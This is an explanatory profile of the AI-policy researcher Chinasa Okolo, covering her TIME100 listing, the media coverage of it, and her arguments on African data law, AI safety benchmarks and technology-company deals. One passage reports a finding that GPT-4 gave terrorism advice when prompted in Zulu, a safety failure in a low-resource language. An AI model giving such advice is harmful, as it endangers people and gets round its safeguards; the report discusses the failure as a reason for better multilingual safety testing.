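# Chinasa T. Okolo's interviews, public recognition and influence on AI policy debates

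## Okolo's career and the 2024 TIME100 AI listing

Chinasa T. Okolo is a Nigerian-American computer scientist who studies how governments, especially African ones, should regulate artificial intelligence (AI) and the data that goes into it. She trained as a researcher in human-computer interaction and moved into policy in 2023 as a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. She has since founded the organisation Technecultura and taken on work for the United Nations and the World Bank. In September 2024 TIME magazine put her on its list of the 100 most influential people in AI, and many later introductions of Okolo mention it. Her effect on policy is harder to establish than this recognition.

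Several papers in Okolo's curriculum vitae, which runs to January 2025, have "Global South" in their titles. The term means the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, taken as a political group. Okolo now usually calls roughly the same countries the "Global Majority", or "Majority World", to stress that most of the world's people live there. She uses "Global Majority" to describe her doctoral research in her website biography.

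Okolo names governance and safety together as her field. AI governance covers the laws, standards, institutions and practices that guide how people build and use AI. Data governance covers the rules on who may collect, share, store and use data, and the bodies that enforce them. AI safety is work to prevent AI systems from causing harm, though people in the field disagree about which harms count. Some mean mainly catastrophes from very capable systems, while others include the discrimination and abuse that existing systems make easier.

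### Research and posts

Okolo grew up in Kansas City, Missouri, the child of Nigerian immigrants. She earned a bachelor's degree in computer science from Pomona College in California in 2018 and went straight on to Cornell University, where she completed a doctorate in 2023. Her research there examined frontline community health workers in rural India and what they thought of AI. She used ethnographic methods, which involve studying people closely where they live and work.

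One of the resulting papers, *"It cannot do all of my work"* (2021), by Okolo, Srujana Kamath, Nicola Dell and Aditya Vashistha, examines how the health workers saw AI-enabled phone apps. Another, *"If it is easy to understand then it will have value"* (2024), concerns explainable AI, meaning methods that show a user why a system gave the answer it did. Okolo also built prototypes of such explanations for people with little experience of technology. A health worker who cannot tell why an app has flagged a patient will struggle to judge when to overrule it, and an explanation written for engineers will not help much.

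Journalists first covered a different part of Okolo's work. Her press list includes features from 2021 in VentureBeat, VICE, Newsweek and Bloomberg. Their headlines concern the gap between rich and poor countries in AI, and the badly paid workers who label, clean and moderate the data used to train AI systems. Okolo therefore had some public profile as a graduate student, three years before TIME listed her.

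Okolo moved to Brookings in August 2023, and her focus shifted from how individuals understand AI to how states should regulate it. Within a year or so she had written for Brookings on inclusive AI governance in the Global South and on reforming data regulation in Africa. Her fellowship has since ended, apparently in 2025. She still listed it as current in a document with entries from January 2025, but the Policy Center for the New South's *Chinasa T. Okolo*, a profile from its 2025 community, calls her a former fellow and the founder and scientific director of Technecultura. Brookings' *Chinasa T. Okolo* also describes the fellowship in the past tense. Carnegie Mellon University's *Chinasa T. Okolo’s CMU Experience Shaped Work in Equitable AI* describes Technecultura as a nonprofit working for global equity in AI. Okolo's biography doesn't give its founding date.

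Her current titles are harder to pin down, because hosts and publishers describe them differently:

| Who describes the posts | United Nations | World Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Okolo, own biography | AI and emerging technologies policy specialist | WBG-Africa Fellow |
| Carnegie Mellon University | AI and emerging tech policy specialist | |

The Global Inclusive Growth Summit's *Dr. Chinasa T. Okolo* is the most specific, listing her as a policy specialist in the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and a World Bank Group (WBG) Africa Fellow. Lawfare's *Chinasa T. Okolo* lists her as an "AI policy advisor at the United Nations", and the Social Science Research Council's *Chinasa T. Okolo* describes her as a consultant to both the UN and the World Bank Group. "Policy specialist" and "WBG Africa Fellow" are the safest wording, since Okolo uses them herself. The other descriptions may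 not conflict with them, because a person can hold a specialist's title on a consultant's contract. But Okolo doesn't specify whether the UN post is a staff job, and "advisor" suggests a seniority that her own title does not.

### The TIME entry

TIME included Okolo in its second TIME100 AI list, published on 5 September 2024. The first had appeared in 2023. The magazine divided the list into leaders, innovators, shapers and thinkers, and placed Okolo among the thinkers. TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2024* (2024) also includes in that category the futurist Ray Kurzweil, the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike, Amanda Askell and Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic. Okolo was an unusual pick in this group because she was a policy fellow one year out of graduate school.

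Chow (2024) explained the choice in *Chinasa T. Okolo*, the short entry that accompanied the listing. Because so much AI development comes out of Silicon Valley, communities in the Global South risk falling behind technologically, suffering from biased systems, or having others exploit their data. Chow wrote that Okolo was trying to reduce those risks through policy advocacy, public speaking and research papers. He credited her with contributing to an international report on AI safety, the African Union's AI strategy and Nigeria's national one. He added that AI could help African countries detect floods and crop diseases, but could also enable harassment on microlending platforms, which make very small loans.

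The examples are well chosen because they involve different kinds of problem. A flood warning's usefulness depends largely on whether the model is accurate and people act on the warning. Harassment by a lender depends more on what the lender is allowed to do with a borrower's personal data, so a better model would not fix it, but a data protection law with a working regulator might.

At the end of the entry, Okolo told Chow, "I'm optimistic that AI could help fuel socioeconomic development," which she said Africa had needed for half a century. But she also worried that "this competition" could leave African countries with less autonomy and prolong "neo-colonial practices" that had already damaged their economies.

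Chow doesn't explain in the entry which competition Okolo meant. It was probably the rivalry between outside powers and their companies for African markets, since Okolo had commented four months earlier for a Voice of America story on the race between China and the United States for Africa. On that reading, the two halves of the quotation are compatible, but it is difficult to get the first without the second. If an African government can buy AI services from several suppliers, keep control of its citizens' data and switch suppliers when terms turn bad, competition between foreign companies could even help it. If it depends on one supplier for computing power, models and data storage, growth may come with less room to make its own rules. The profile doesn't establish which of these situations is more common, and Okolo offered no mechanism or case there, so her position needs an argument from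 elsewhere.

### What the list measures

To select the list, a team of TIME journalists led by Emma Barker and Ayesha Javed consulted their sources and people from the 2023 list (TIME, 2024). According to the magazine's press release, staff also asked industry leaders and dozens of experts for nominations (TIME, 2024). The stated purpose was to bring people with opposing views of AI into dialogue and open those views to readers. TIME also held events for the people it listed, and according to Okolo's press list, she appears in the magazine's report on one such dinner that month.

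Informed journalists chose the list by editorial judgment, without scoring people or testing whether a law or a budget had changed because of them. Ninety-one of the 100 people on the 2024 list had not been on the 2023 one. TIME took this as a sign of how fast the field was changing, but its staff had also set out to find "the best new additions". A preference for new names explains this turnover more easily than a near-complete change in who holds influence within twelve months. Herzlich (2024) reported in the New York Post article *No ‘Time’ for Musk* that the list left out Elon Musk, who had founded the AI company xAI the year before, while the actress Scarlett Johansson appeared on the cover. A ranking by power over the industry would probably not have produced those choices.

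Chow's wording is also more modest than the list's title. Chow described Okolo's effort and participation, writing that she "is trying to mitigate" risks, has "contributed passages" to documents and is "raising awareness", but did not credit her with any change in policy. The listing is decent evidence that well-connected people in AI knew Okolo's work and thought it worth attention in mid-2024, but not that the work affected policy.

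### The coverage that followed

Nigerian outlets reported the honour at once, mostly in TIME's own terms. Peoples Gazette ran *Computer scientist Chinasa Okolo makes Time Magazine’s 100 most influential people* (2024) the next day and described the contributions Chow had credited to her. BellaNaija's *Chinasa T. Okolo Named Among TIME100 Most Influential People in Artificial Intelligence* paraphrased the entry. BusinessDay added her research interests and repeated the flood detection, crop disease and microlending examples. Nigerian Bulletin covered Okolo alongside Kauna Malgwi, who was also on the list and chaired the Nigerian chapter of a content moderators' union. Tech and Biz's *One of the Most Influential Women in AI* (2024) misreported the honour as a place on a list of the 100 most influential women in tech and AI from a publication it called "Times New York".

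Readers of these pieces would have learned that Okolo worried about bias and exploitation, but not what she wanted an African government to do about either.

Pomona College's *TIME Magazine Names Chinasa T. Okolo ’18 One of 100 Most Influential* is a warm alumni profile in which Okolo argues for AI literacy, the ability of ordinary users to understand and question these systems. She told the college that people had been interacting with AI for decades without recognising it, and that the current boom gave her a chance to show why AI literacy matters. She thought people on social media were enamoured with the possibilities but did not understand the implications for bias, inequality and the climate. Her point also relates to the health workers in India, and she had acted on it through AI workshops for school pupils and an online course on AI equity that she says has reached almost 5,000 learners.

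The clearest exception is the interview *How Infrastructure, Education can Boost Africa’s Adoption of AI, Development*, in which Umukoro mentioned the TIME listing in the introduction and then asked Okolo about the adoption of AI in Africa.

Okolo also appeared on the BBC's *Focus on Africa* podcast in September 2024 and gave an interview to Channels TV, a Nigerian broadcaster, in October. Her press list gives only the month and outlet for each, so it is unclear how thoroughly either covered her arguments. She lists both under features, with the TIME and Pomona pieces, and puts her contributions to news stories under commentary, which suggests the broadcasts were at least partly about her.

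The commentary heading also allows a rough comparison of Okolo's media commentary before and after the TIME listing. She lists eleven items there from November 2023 to August 2024, including stories in Scientific American, MIT Technology Review, The Washington Post and the New York Times. In July 2024 she also set out her case for data rules on a podcast, Brookings' *Shifting the narrative on AI in Africa* (2024). She lists five more items in September and October 2024. The pace roughly doubled, but one of the five is TIME's report of its own dinner, and with so few items the increase could simply reflect a busy autumn. Reporters were clearly already contacting her before the list came out, though the listing may have somewhat increased her public profile.

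In December 2024, soon after the TIME listing, Forbes included Okolo in its first 30 Under 30 selection for AI. According to UNA-NCA, a United Nations association in the Washington area, New African magazine also named her one of its Most Influential Africans of 2024. She had earlier been named one of the 100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics in 2021 and selected in 2023 for two programmes for promising young researchers in engineering and management science. These lists are only weakly independent of each other, because editors read one another's selections and a nominee already recognised by TIME is an easier choice for the next panel.

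### The report of November 2026

On 7 November 2026, XOL Africa reported the honour as news again in *Nigerian-American AI researcher Chinasa Okolo named among TIME’s most influential people* (2026), writing that Okolo "has been recognized" on TIME's list and that the US Mission in Nigeria had celebrated it. The headline and opening give no year for the list, so a reader would naturally assume it was new.

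The US Mission's post probably refers to Chinasa Okolo's 2024 listing. Her own records show a single TIME listing, dated September 2024. TIME published its 2026 edition on 27 August (Jacobs, 2026, *How We Chose the 2026 TIME100 AI*), so early November would be late for a reaction to it. The Mission also regularly posts about Nigerian-Americans when there is no recent event to mark. In August 2026, it highlighted an entrepreneur for having founded an accounting software company, according to Vanguard News' *Meet Nigeria's George Azih celebrated by US for fintech innovation* (2026). QED.NG's *US Embassy celebrates Nigerian-American Wendy Okolo for NASA achievements* describes a similar post about Wendy Okolo, an aerospace engineer, which went back to the doctorate she earned at 26. A second listing for Chinasa Okolo in 2026 is possible, but it is more likely that a news report presented the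 2024 honour as a new one.

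## Podcasts and talks on data rules and AI safety in Africa

In longer interviews, Okolo has said that African governments should start from the data protection laws many of them already have, update those laws for AI and give regulators the means to enforce them. Coverage of her TIME listing mostly left this out. She also wants AI safety to include harms that people in Global Majority countries already suffer. She argued for data law at length in 2024 and for this wider idea of safety from early 2025. Over the same period, she went from dismissing the idea that AI could escape human control to co-writing papers that take catastrophic risks seriously.

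### A sceptical start in 2023

In November 2023, three months after joining Brookings, Okolo appeared on Sagecast, Pomona College's podcast. When a host asked what worried her about AI, she said "not many things". Her main concern was that AI would serve large corporations and widen existing gaps in policing, health care, education and economic opportunity.

She had little patience for stories about AI taking over the world, and found it sad that some of the field's pioneers were spreading them. People collect the data, train the models and choose where to use them, she said, so "AI will never take control on its own." People do make these choices, but her conclusion doesn't follow, because they can still fail to predict or correct what a system does once it is running.

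Okolo's claims about the workers who prepare training data were better supported. She said that most of them are low-paid people in developing regions who spend monotonous days at a computer, and that the people who design the systems rarely hear their views. She later told Umukoro, more hopefully, that data labelling could help Kenya develop an AI industry and give labellers a chance to train as engineers. Both accounts could be right, but she gave no figures on how many labellers move into engineering.

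For people doing the work now, labour law is probably more useful than the prospect of a better job later. In September 2024, Kenyan courts allowed former Facebook moderators to pursue a $1.6 billion claim of unfair treatment under the country's labour laws, according to the Tony Blair Institute's 2025 policy paper *How Leaders in the Global South Can Devise AI Regulation*.

### Data law as a route to regulating AI

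Okolo made her main case for using existing law in July 2024 on Foresight Africa, a Brookings podcast hosted by the economist Landry Signé. AI systems depend on data, and she feared that outside companies would increasingly target marginalised communities to get it. She said African countries would need time to write comprehensive AI laws, and she knew of none that had enacted a formal AI policy. But 36 of the 54 countries already had data protection laws, which she considered quite robust. If governments updated these laws for AI and enforced them, people would have some protection in the meantime. She also recommended looking for gaps in health, labour and education policy.

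This practical argument doesn't require anyone to agree on a definition of AI. Okolo takes data regulation to cover everything from the production of data to its use, so the same law could apply to a company recording voices to train a speech model and to a lender searching a borrower's contacts. The count of 36 dates from mid-2024 and is probably low by now. It also includes laws regardless of how well they protect people. Okolo herself said that Kenya had actively pursued violators but that enforcement was still small compared with the amount of bad practice.

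Okolo wanted the African Union (AU) to help with enforcement. The AU's treaty on cybersecurity and personal data protection, the Malabo Convention, had only 15 ratifications at the time. She wasn't sure how much this mattered, since most African countries had data protections before the convention was ratified. Her model was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data law, which she thought governments enforced well.

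Brookings went further than Okolo in its summary of the episode, stating that the AU "has the capacity to enforce" data protection across the continent, which is doubtful. The GDPR applies directly in every EU country, and national regulators can fine companies under it. The Malabo Convention binds only the states that ratify it, and the AU cannot fine a company in a member state. The AU could more realistically train investigators, draft model clauses and help national regulators work together on cross-border cases. Okolo's abstract for an April 2025 talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT LIDS, *AI4 Society Seminar*, 2025) fits this smaller role better. In it she called for harmonised data regulation across Africa and named fragmented policy and limited enforcement capacity as the existing problems.

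She gave Signé several reasons why governments had been slow to legislate. The most prominent was that officials knew too little about AI and data, and she added that African leaders tend to be much older than the people they govern. Some countries were also dealing with war or civil unrest, and she thought schools and health care should come before AI. She didn't think slow regulation was necessarily bad, because a rushed law could be a poor one. But she insisted that a national AI strategy, which sets goals, was no substitute for regulation.

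Weak enforcement is the most serious problem for this route, because its main attraction is that the laws already exist. Amending the law will change little if a regulator has nobody who can examine how a company trained its model. The Tony Blair Institute describes this shortage of experts across the Global South, along with regulators' unfamiliarity with new legal tools. But it also reports that in July 2024, Nigeria's competition and consumer protection agency fined Meta $220 million for breaking local data protection law, citing unauthorised appropriation of Nigerian users' data. The fine suggests that an African regulator can act against one of the world's largest companies. It is less clear whether the regulator could also check hundreds of small lenders, schools and clinics, where most people's data is probably at risk too.

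The government may also misuse the data. Okolo told Umukoro that Nigerian officials had targeted journalists and that AI tools must not help them do it. The researcher Bulelani Jili writes in Georgetown University's *Chinese Technology in Africa* (2025) that sellers presented surveillance technology to African governments as almost a cure-all, while too little was done about state capacity and data protection law. A regulator that answers to the ministry that bought this technology is unlikely to restrain that ministry. When Signé asked about good policymaking, Okolo recommended involving civil society and the public, which would help, but she didn't discuss how to keep a regulator independent.

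### Would regulation drive away investment?

Some critics worry that countries that regulate early will lose investment to those that don't. The Tony Blair Institute reports a similar concern about data localisation rules, which require companies to store and process data inside a country. Critics say these rules could hinder international collaboration and restrict access to funding. The institute also notes that India told companies to seek government approval before launching new AI tools, then withdrew the requirement after the industry objected.

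But the institute itself rejects the idea that regulation and innovation necessarily conflict. It argues that businesses need some certainty about the rules, and that badly tested systems can cause harm that slows adoption. It also warns that doing nothing has consequences, while Okolo is more patient with slow regulation.

Okolo didn't answer the investment objection directly on Foresight Africa, but some of her proposals there bear on it. She wanted AI regulation to include funding for startups and research labs, and she wanted governments to invest in local data centres, which is different from forcing companies to use them. The objection therefore seems stronger against strict localisation than against her plan, since amending a familiar law unsettles investors less than passing a new one. Harmonised rules could even help, because a startup selling in ten countries would have fewer legal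 differences to deal with.

Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, make the stronger claim that safety measures attract users and investors. Their best example is M-PESA, the Kenyan mobile money service, whose security and institutional backing reassured users and helped it spread. The analogy is reasonable, but M-PESA also met an obvious need, and one success can't show how much the safeguards contributed. They also say cybercrime cost African nations $4.12 billion, or 10% of GDP, in 2021. This is plainly wrong, because $4.12 billion is about 3% of Kenya's GDP alone. Comparing investment before and after African countries tightened their data laws would give better evidence for either side.

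### A wider idea of AI safety

Data law doesn't cover many of the ways an AI system can hurt people. A translation tool could follow every privacy rule and still mistranslate a prescription. Tech Policy Press' *Why the global AI safety agenda cannot see African harms* reports that machines have mistranslated antibiotics as insecticides, and that safety tests of leading models rarely reveal such failures because they seldom include the languages concerned.

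Okolo (2025) makes her fullest argument for changing this in *A new writing series*, the essay that opened a Brookings project on AI safety in the Global Majority. She writes that the field is too centred on the West and has paid too much attention to speculative existential risks compared with present harms. Several popular benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that developers use to compare models, draw heavily on American law, politics and culture, and developers have treated the US bar exam as a measure of ability. Her most concrete proposal is to add tests such as the West African school-leaving exam, Brazil's national high school exam and Thailand's medical licensing exam.

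These would show whether a model knows things that matter outside the United States, but not whether it is safe. A model could do well on a West African biology exam and still give dangerous instructions to someone who asks in Hausa. Okolo's next paper on the subject, *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025), reports that OpenAI's GPT-4, a model from 2023, gave advice on committing terrorism when prompted in Zulu. Newer models may not repeat that failure, but only tests in Zulu can establish this. The University of Cape Town's *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) calls for benchmarks in at least 25 African languages. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) tries to identify which languages are strong candidates and what resources they still lack.

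Okolo moderated the Brookings project's webinar on 19 February 2025, and her guests disagreed about what AI safety meant. In Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), Ben Kereopa-Yorke, a master's student in Australia, said AI safety should be about controlling present damage, including the water and power that data centres use. Craig Ramlal, a lecturer at the University of the West Indies, wanted it to cover economic resilience and environmental sustainability. Grace Chege of the ILINA Program, which trains early-career AI safety researchers in Africa, kept closer to the usual meaning, defining it as preventing harm to society from the most advanced systems, including current risks that could grow.

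Chege's version is easier to act on. A tester can check how a model answers in Zulu, but it is much less clear how to test it for the economic resilience of the Caribbean. Such problems may be just as important, but they need trade, labour or climate policy, and calling them AI safety doesn't make it clearer who should fix them. Okolo doesn't say in her essay where the boundary of AI safety should be. For example, she has criticised the treatment of data workers since at least Sagecast, but none of the essay's five recommendations mentions them.

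Her view of extreme risks had changed by May 2025. In their paper, Okolo, Wiaterek and Abungu warn that advanced AI could cause mass devastation "or even human extinction". They ask the Africa AI Council, a new body set up through an alliance of African governments, to create a permanent regional task force on safety and security. The wording may not be Okolo's, but she put her name to it eighteen months after saying that AI would never take control. Such a task force would have a lot to do. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025) cites a finding that only 26.8% of the states measured showed any concrete activity on safety, accuracy or reliability.

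### DeepSeek and African startups

The day after the webinar, Okolo discussed data law, safety benchmarks and the exploitation of data workers on Into Africa, a podcast from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The episode, *DeepSeek’s AI is cheap. Is this a game-changer for African startups?*, was prompted by a cheap model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a month earlier. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the model mattered to African developers because they could download it, modify it and adapt it to languages such as Swahili, Hausa or Amharic.

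How much independence this gives a startup depends on how it uses the model. A startup that runs DeepSeek on its own servers keeps control of its customers' data and can test the system itself. Renting the model through another company's cloud sends the data to that company, much as using OpenAI would. Bloomberg's *Big Take* reports that Huawei and DeepSeek have been pitching African startups a combined cloud and AI service, so many may end up renting.

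Chege said at the Brookings webinar that the companies releasing open models decide alone which parts to share, and that governments competing over AI may push them to share less. Cheap open models make Okolo's local benchmarks more feasible, but African researchers lack processors, reliable electricity and funding, so even a free model can be expensive to study.

### The exam cases

Okolo gave her most specific examples of AI harms in Africa at a roundtable on safe and trusted AI on 20 February 2026. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026), she said that AI had graded standardised exams at universities in Nigeria and South Africa, and that students had trouble challenging their scores. She said these cases came up on Twitter but had not become mainstream news outside those countries. She also said that when she searched databases of AI incidents for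 "Africa", she got results about African Americans. She wanted better records so that governments could write suitable rules and hold the right people responsible.

She named no university, grading system or number of students, so the cases need checking before they can count as evidence. The lack of detail tends to support her complaint about missing records. A useful record would include the institution, the software, the difference between the machine's marks and a human examiner's, and the outcome of the appeals. Without those details, nobody can tell whether the grading model was faulty or the university refused to hear complaints, and those problems need different remedies.

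Okolo's ideas about safety and data law both apply to the exam cases. Nigeria and South Africa have data protection laws that restrict some fully automated decisions, so a student might be able to demand that a person review the mark. A few such complaints would be a simple way to test whether existing law can do what Okolo hopes. At the Digital Watch roundtable, she also called for AI safety institutes, public bodies that could test systems without relying on foreign lenders or donors.

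### Severe risks in African conditions

Okolo co-authored *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by ILINA researchers. It argues that a model can pass safety tests designed in the West and still be dangerous under African conditions. The paper considers only severe harm, defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or losses equal to 5% of a country's GDP.

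The 5% rule defines the threshold for economic damage as a share of a country's annual output, because a fixed sum is a much larger share of a small economy than of a large one. Anthropic and OpenAI set their thresholds at hundreds of billions of dollars. A loss of $200 billion would be about 6% of Britain's annual output but roughly 150% of Kenya's. Under the 5% rule, the threshold would be about $6.5 billion for Kenya and $40 million for São Tomé and Príncipe, Africa's smallest economy.

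The paper then breaks risk into a hazard (the source of danger), a vulnerability (the weakness that lets it do damage) and exposure (where the two meet). In January 2026, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million plan to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. Only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity, and the region has about a third of the health workers it needs for universal coverage. If the model gave bad advice about an infectious disease, a well-staffed hospital would probably catch the mistake, but an overstretched clinic might not, and many clinics could make the same mistake at once. Testing the model alone would miss this difference, because the hazard is the same in both places.

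This is a good reason to test AI systems in the settings where people will use them. The paper offers a method for finding such risks but does not show a model passing Western tests and then causing severe harm in Africa. Ireri and colleagues conclude that, for AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, African conditions are more likely to expose failures that could happen anywhere than to create distinct ones.

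The exam cases would also fall outside the paper's criteria, which cover only harms that are sudden and would not have been possible without advanced AI. Under these criteria, 1,000 deaths over a decade are a societal impact that needs other methods. Okolo asks safety researchers to consider more kinds of harm, while the ILINA paper makes a case for considering more places. A reader can accept either argument without the other, and the case for more places is easier to make to a developer who cares only about catastrophes.

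Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, went further than Okolo at the roundtable. He said the rogue-AI scenarios had no chance of happening, though he thought a few scientists should still study them. He saw threats to democracy and social harmony as Africa's real existential risks. He also said that many of his colleagues in government think AI is just ChatGPT.

Okolo appeared on the technology podcast Hanselminutes in July 2026, and a main subject of the episode was policymakers' difficulty in keeping up with AI (Hanselman, *Who is left behind when AI moves fast?*, 2026). She had given Signé much the same explanation for slow legislation two years earlier, but said that slowness was not necessarily bad. Slow legislation is more worrying the faster AI develops. A country that takes longer to pass an AI law relies on its data regulator for longer, so Okolo's case for patience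 depends on whether that regulator has enough staff and money.

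## The 2026 interview on technology companies and government AI deals

A lack of trained staff weakens African data regulators and also makes it harder for governments to judge AI deals before signing them. In a February 2026 interview in *Multilateralism*, shortly before the India AI Impact Summit, Okolo (2026) told Global Majority governments to be wary of partnerships with technology companies.

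The interview was part of a series by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, with the Aapti Institute and The Maybe. The series' editors, Deshmukh and Samdub, write in *Beyond Impact Lingo* (2026) that they tried to "pre-bunk" a new kind of AI hype before the summit. They were looking for criticism, and no company responds to Okolo in the piece, so her claims need checking against other evidence.

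### Who drafts the strategies?

Okolo said that every policy discussion she joins includes someone from a company such as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI or Hugging Face. She criticized Meta most, saying it promotes its open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, while avoiding questions about harm on platforms such as WhatsApp. She also said that companies had helped draft national AI strategies, including Nigeria's, and pushed governments to weaken privacy rules.

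Companies plausibly attend these meetings, but their attendance doesn't show that they changed anything. Okolo is a little more specific in *Corporate Interests Must Not Co-Opt Africa's AI Moment*, an essay she wrote around the same time for The Pan African Review. She says there that Google, Meta and Microsoft supported the drafting of Nigeria's strategy. She contributed to the strategy, so she may have seen this first-hand, but she doesn't say what the support was. It could range from paying for a workshop to writing a clause on data, and only a comparison of the drafts with the companies' submissions could show how much influence they had.

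Company involvement in Nigeria's AI programmes is better documented. Okolo's *Press* page lists two 2024 stories that she commented on. Rest of World reported in June that a little-known startup was behind the country's first government-backed large language model, and Semafor reported in September that Nigeria was beginning its AI push with a Google-backed fund. Judging by their headlines, the stories are about companies building and funding AI, which is different from writing the rules for it. A government might still hesitate to regulate a company that funds its startups, though Nigeria has fined Meta while cooperating with large technology companies.

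Okolo's best example of technology companies influencing regulation comes from Brazil. She writes in The Pan African Review that lobbying by OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Google in 2025 led the government to remove content recommendation algorithms from the high-risk category in its AI legislation. She expects African governments to be more exposed to such influence, because they have less regulatory capacity and at least 20 of them have now published AI strategies or policy frameworks. This is plausible, but the Brazilian case involves lobbying and doesn't show that a training programme or a free computing grant would have the same effect.

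The essay also stretches "corporate capture" to cover foundations, aid agencies and UN bodies that pay for African research and policy work. These organisations can steer a strategy towards their own priorities, but their conflict of interest is different because they don't sell AI to the government they advise. Okolo works for the UN and the World Bank, which are the kind of institution she is warning about.

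Her remedies include independent regulators with their own public funding, better salaries for officials, joint negotiation by African countries and more use of local products. Most of these need money that governments are short of. Her cheapest remedy is to make companies disclose their lobbying and publish the full terms of their partnerships with governments, which would also produce the evidence that her claim about Nigeria lacks.

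### When the discount ends

Okolo's second warning is that a company may offer a government low prices for the first couple of years, but the system may become too expensive to keep as use grows. The government would then have spent money on something it can no longer use.

Suppose a ministry has $600,000 a year for a chatbot that answers questions about public services. The company selling it normally charges 5 cents per conversation, but charges 1 cent for the first two years. These figures are invented.

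| Year | Conversations | Price each | Annual bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 million | 1 cent | $100,000 |
| 2 | 20 million | 1 cent | $200,000 |
| 3 | 30 million | 5 cents | $1,500,000 |

In the third year the bill is two and a half times the budget. Neither the price rise nor the growth in use would have caused this alone. At the discounted price, 30 million conversations would cost $300,000, and at the full price the original 10 million would cost $500,000. An official who checked only one of these changes would have concluded that the ministry could afford the bill.

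The main objection to Okolo's warning is that AI of a given quality has tended to get cheaper quickly. If the normal price fell from 5 cents to 2 by the third year, the ministry would be exactly on budget. But it only benefits from falling prices if the contract requires the supplier to pass them on or if it can switch suppliers, which is hard once staff and records depend on one system. A ministry could protect itself by agreeing a maximum price for later years before it accepts the discount. Okolo herself advised employing analysts to work out the long-term costs. She named no government that had run into this problem, so her warning is sound budgeting advice more than a documented pattern.

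Another option is to own the machines. On Computer Says Maybe, a podcast that combined parts of Okolo's interview with others from the series, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru said that her research institute could buy its own computing cluster for about $400,000, while renting the equivalent in the cloud would cost almost $2 million a year. On those figures, the purchase would pay for itself in under three months if the machines were busy most of the time. A ministry would also have to pay for electricity and technicians.

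### Kenya's health data

Okolo also warned that contracts may give companies access to sensitive data, and that governments may not notice because they lack the expertise to understand the terms. Devex's *The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit* reports that French president Emmanuel Macron similarly warned countries at the summit against becoming mere data mines for foreign companies.

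Her example was a health agreement between Kenya and the United States, which she said would give the US access to sensitive Kenyan data "for decades". The two governments signed it on 4 December 2025. It runs for five years and commits the US to providing up to $1.6 billion, mainly for work on HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, according to Health Policy Watch's *Kenya’s High Court Suspends US Health Deal*. A separate agreement covers data sharing, so any access lasting decades would have to come from its terms, but Okolo cited no clause.

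Kenyan judges intervened almost at once. On 10 December, the High Court blocked the transfer of health data under the agreement, in response to a petition from the Consumers Federation of Kenya. The judge issued this temporary order before hearing the other side, according to Afriwise's *High Court Temporarily Restrains Implementation of Kenya–US Health Framework*. The Standard's *Why court has barred US-Kenya Sh207 billion deal* explains that the government could still proceed with the rest of the deal. On 19 December, a second judge suspended the whole framework in response to a petition from Senator Okiya Omtatah. JURIST's *Kenya dispatch* (2025) reports that his petition also complained that neither the public nor parliament had had a proper say. The agreement was still on hold as of March 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

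Both governments defended the deal. An American official said that the data would not include personally identifiable information and was "purely owned by the government of Kenya", according to allAfrica's *U.S. Says Only Epidemiological Data Will Be Shared Amid Privacy Fears*. Kenya's health secretary, Aden Duale, said the deal respected the country's sovereignty and data protection laws, and promised to show the court the full documents, according to allAfrica's *MOH Vows Full Disclosure in Court to Defend Suspended Health Data Deal* (2025). The American assurance addresses the worry about exposed patients better than it addresses Okolo's concern, because data without names can still be valuable for training a model, and a country can still give it away for too little in return. The first court order covered epidemiological data as well as personal records.

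The Kenyan case supports Okolo's claim that such deals can contain contested data terms. It is weaker evidence about companies, since both parties were governments. It also fits poorly with her explanation, because Kenya's health ministry defended the data provisions in public and so doesn't seem to have missed them. A consumer group and a senator used existing laws to object, and more analysts inside the ministry might not have changed anything. Both agreements were on the ministry's website by January 2026, according to JURIST's *Kenya’s Health Data Deal With the US* (2026). Publishing them before the signing would have let the same critics object while the terms could still change.

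### What partners bring

Governments that accept these deals are often choosing between a flawed offer and no offer. Kenya's ministry was defending funding to treat and prevent deadly diseases, and a better data clause would not replace that funding.

Companies make the same argument about computing and skills. Okolo says that when she raised corporate capture on a panel at a 2025 technology summit in Morocco, an employee of an American chip company replied by listing the firm's projects across Africa. She took the reply as a sign of the problem, because free computing and training don't cancel out lobbying against regulation. She is right that the list didn't answer her, but researchers still need a source of processors.

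Okolo (2026) gives some of the best figures for the companies' side in *Strategic Geopolitical Competition and Africa’s AI Future*. She cites a UN Development Programme analysis that found only about 5% of Africa's AI researchers have the computing power they need, while the rest rely on shared or free tools. In the third quarter of 2025, African AI startups raised $14 million of the $47.8 billion raised worldwide, or 0.03%. No plausible increase in African research budgets would soon close a gap that large.

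In *A Lesson for the Global Majority on External AI Influence*, a newsletter post written during the summit, Okolo said she was "not completely opposed" to corporate or philanthropic partnerships, because for many countries they are the main reliable way to fund AI research. She asked governments to enter them cautiously and with local priorities in mind. In a part of the interview that appears on Computer Says Maybe but not in the printed version, she added that interest in AI was drawing attention and funders to basic problems such as electricity, schools and health care, and that those improvements would be useful even if the AI bubble popped.

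Okolo disagrees with the companies mostly about the terms of the deals and the dependence they create. She told the interviewers that grand projects may fail when the priorities of powerful governments or companies change, and there is some evidence for this. In 2023, Britain and its partners pledged £80 million for AI development focused on sub-Saharan Africa, and Okolo says there have been few updates since. The US has dismantled its aid agency, USAID, which had supported digital projects in many African countries.

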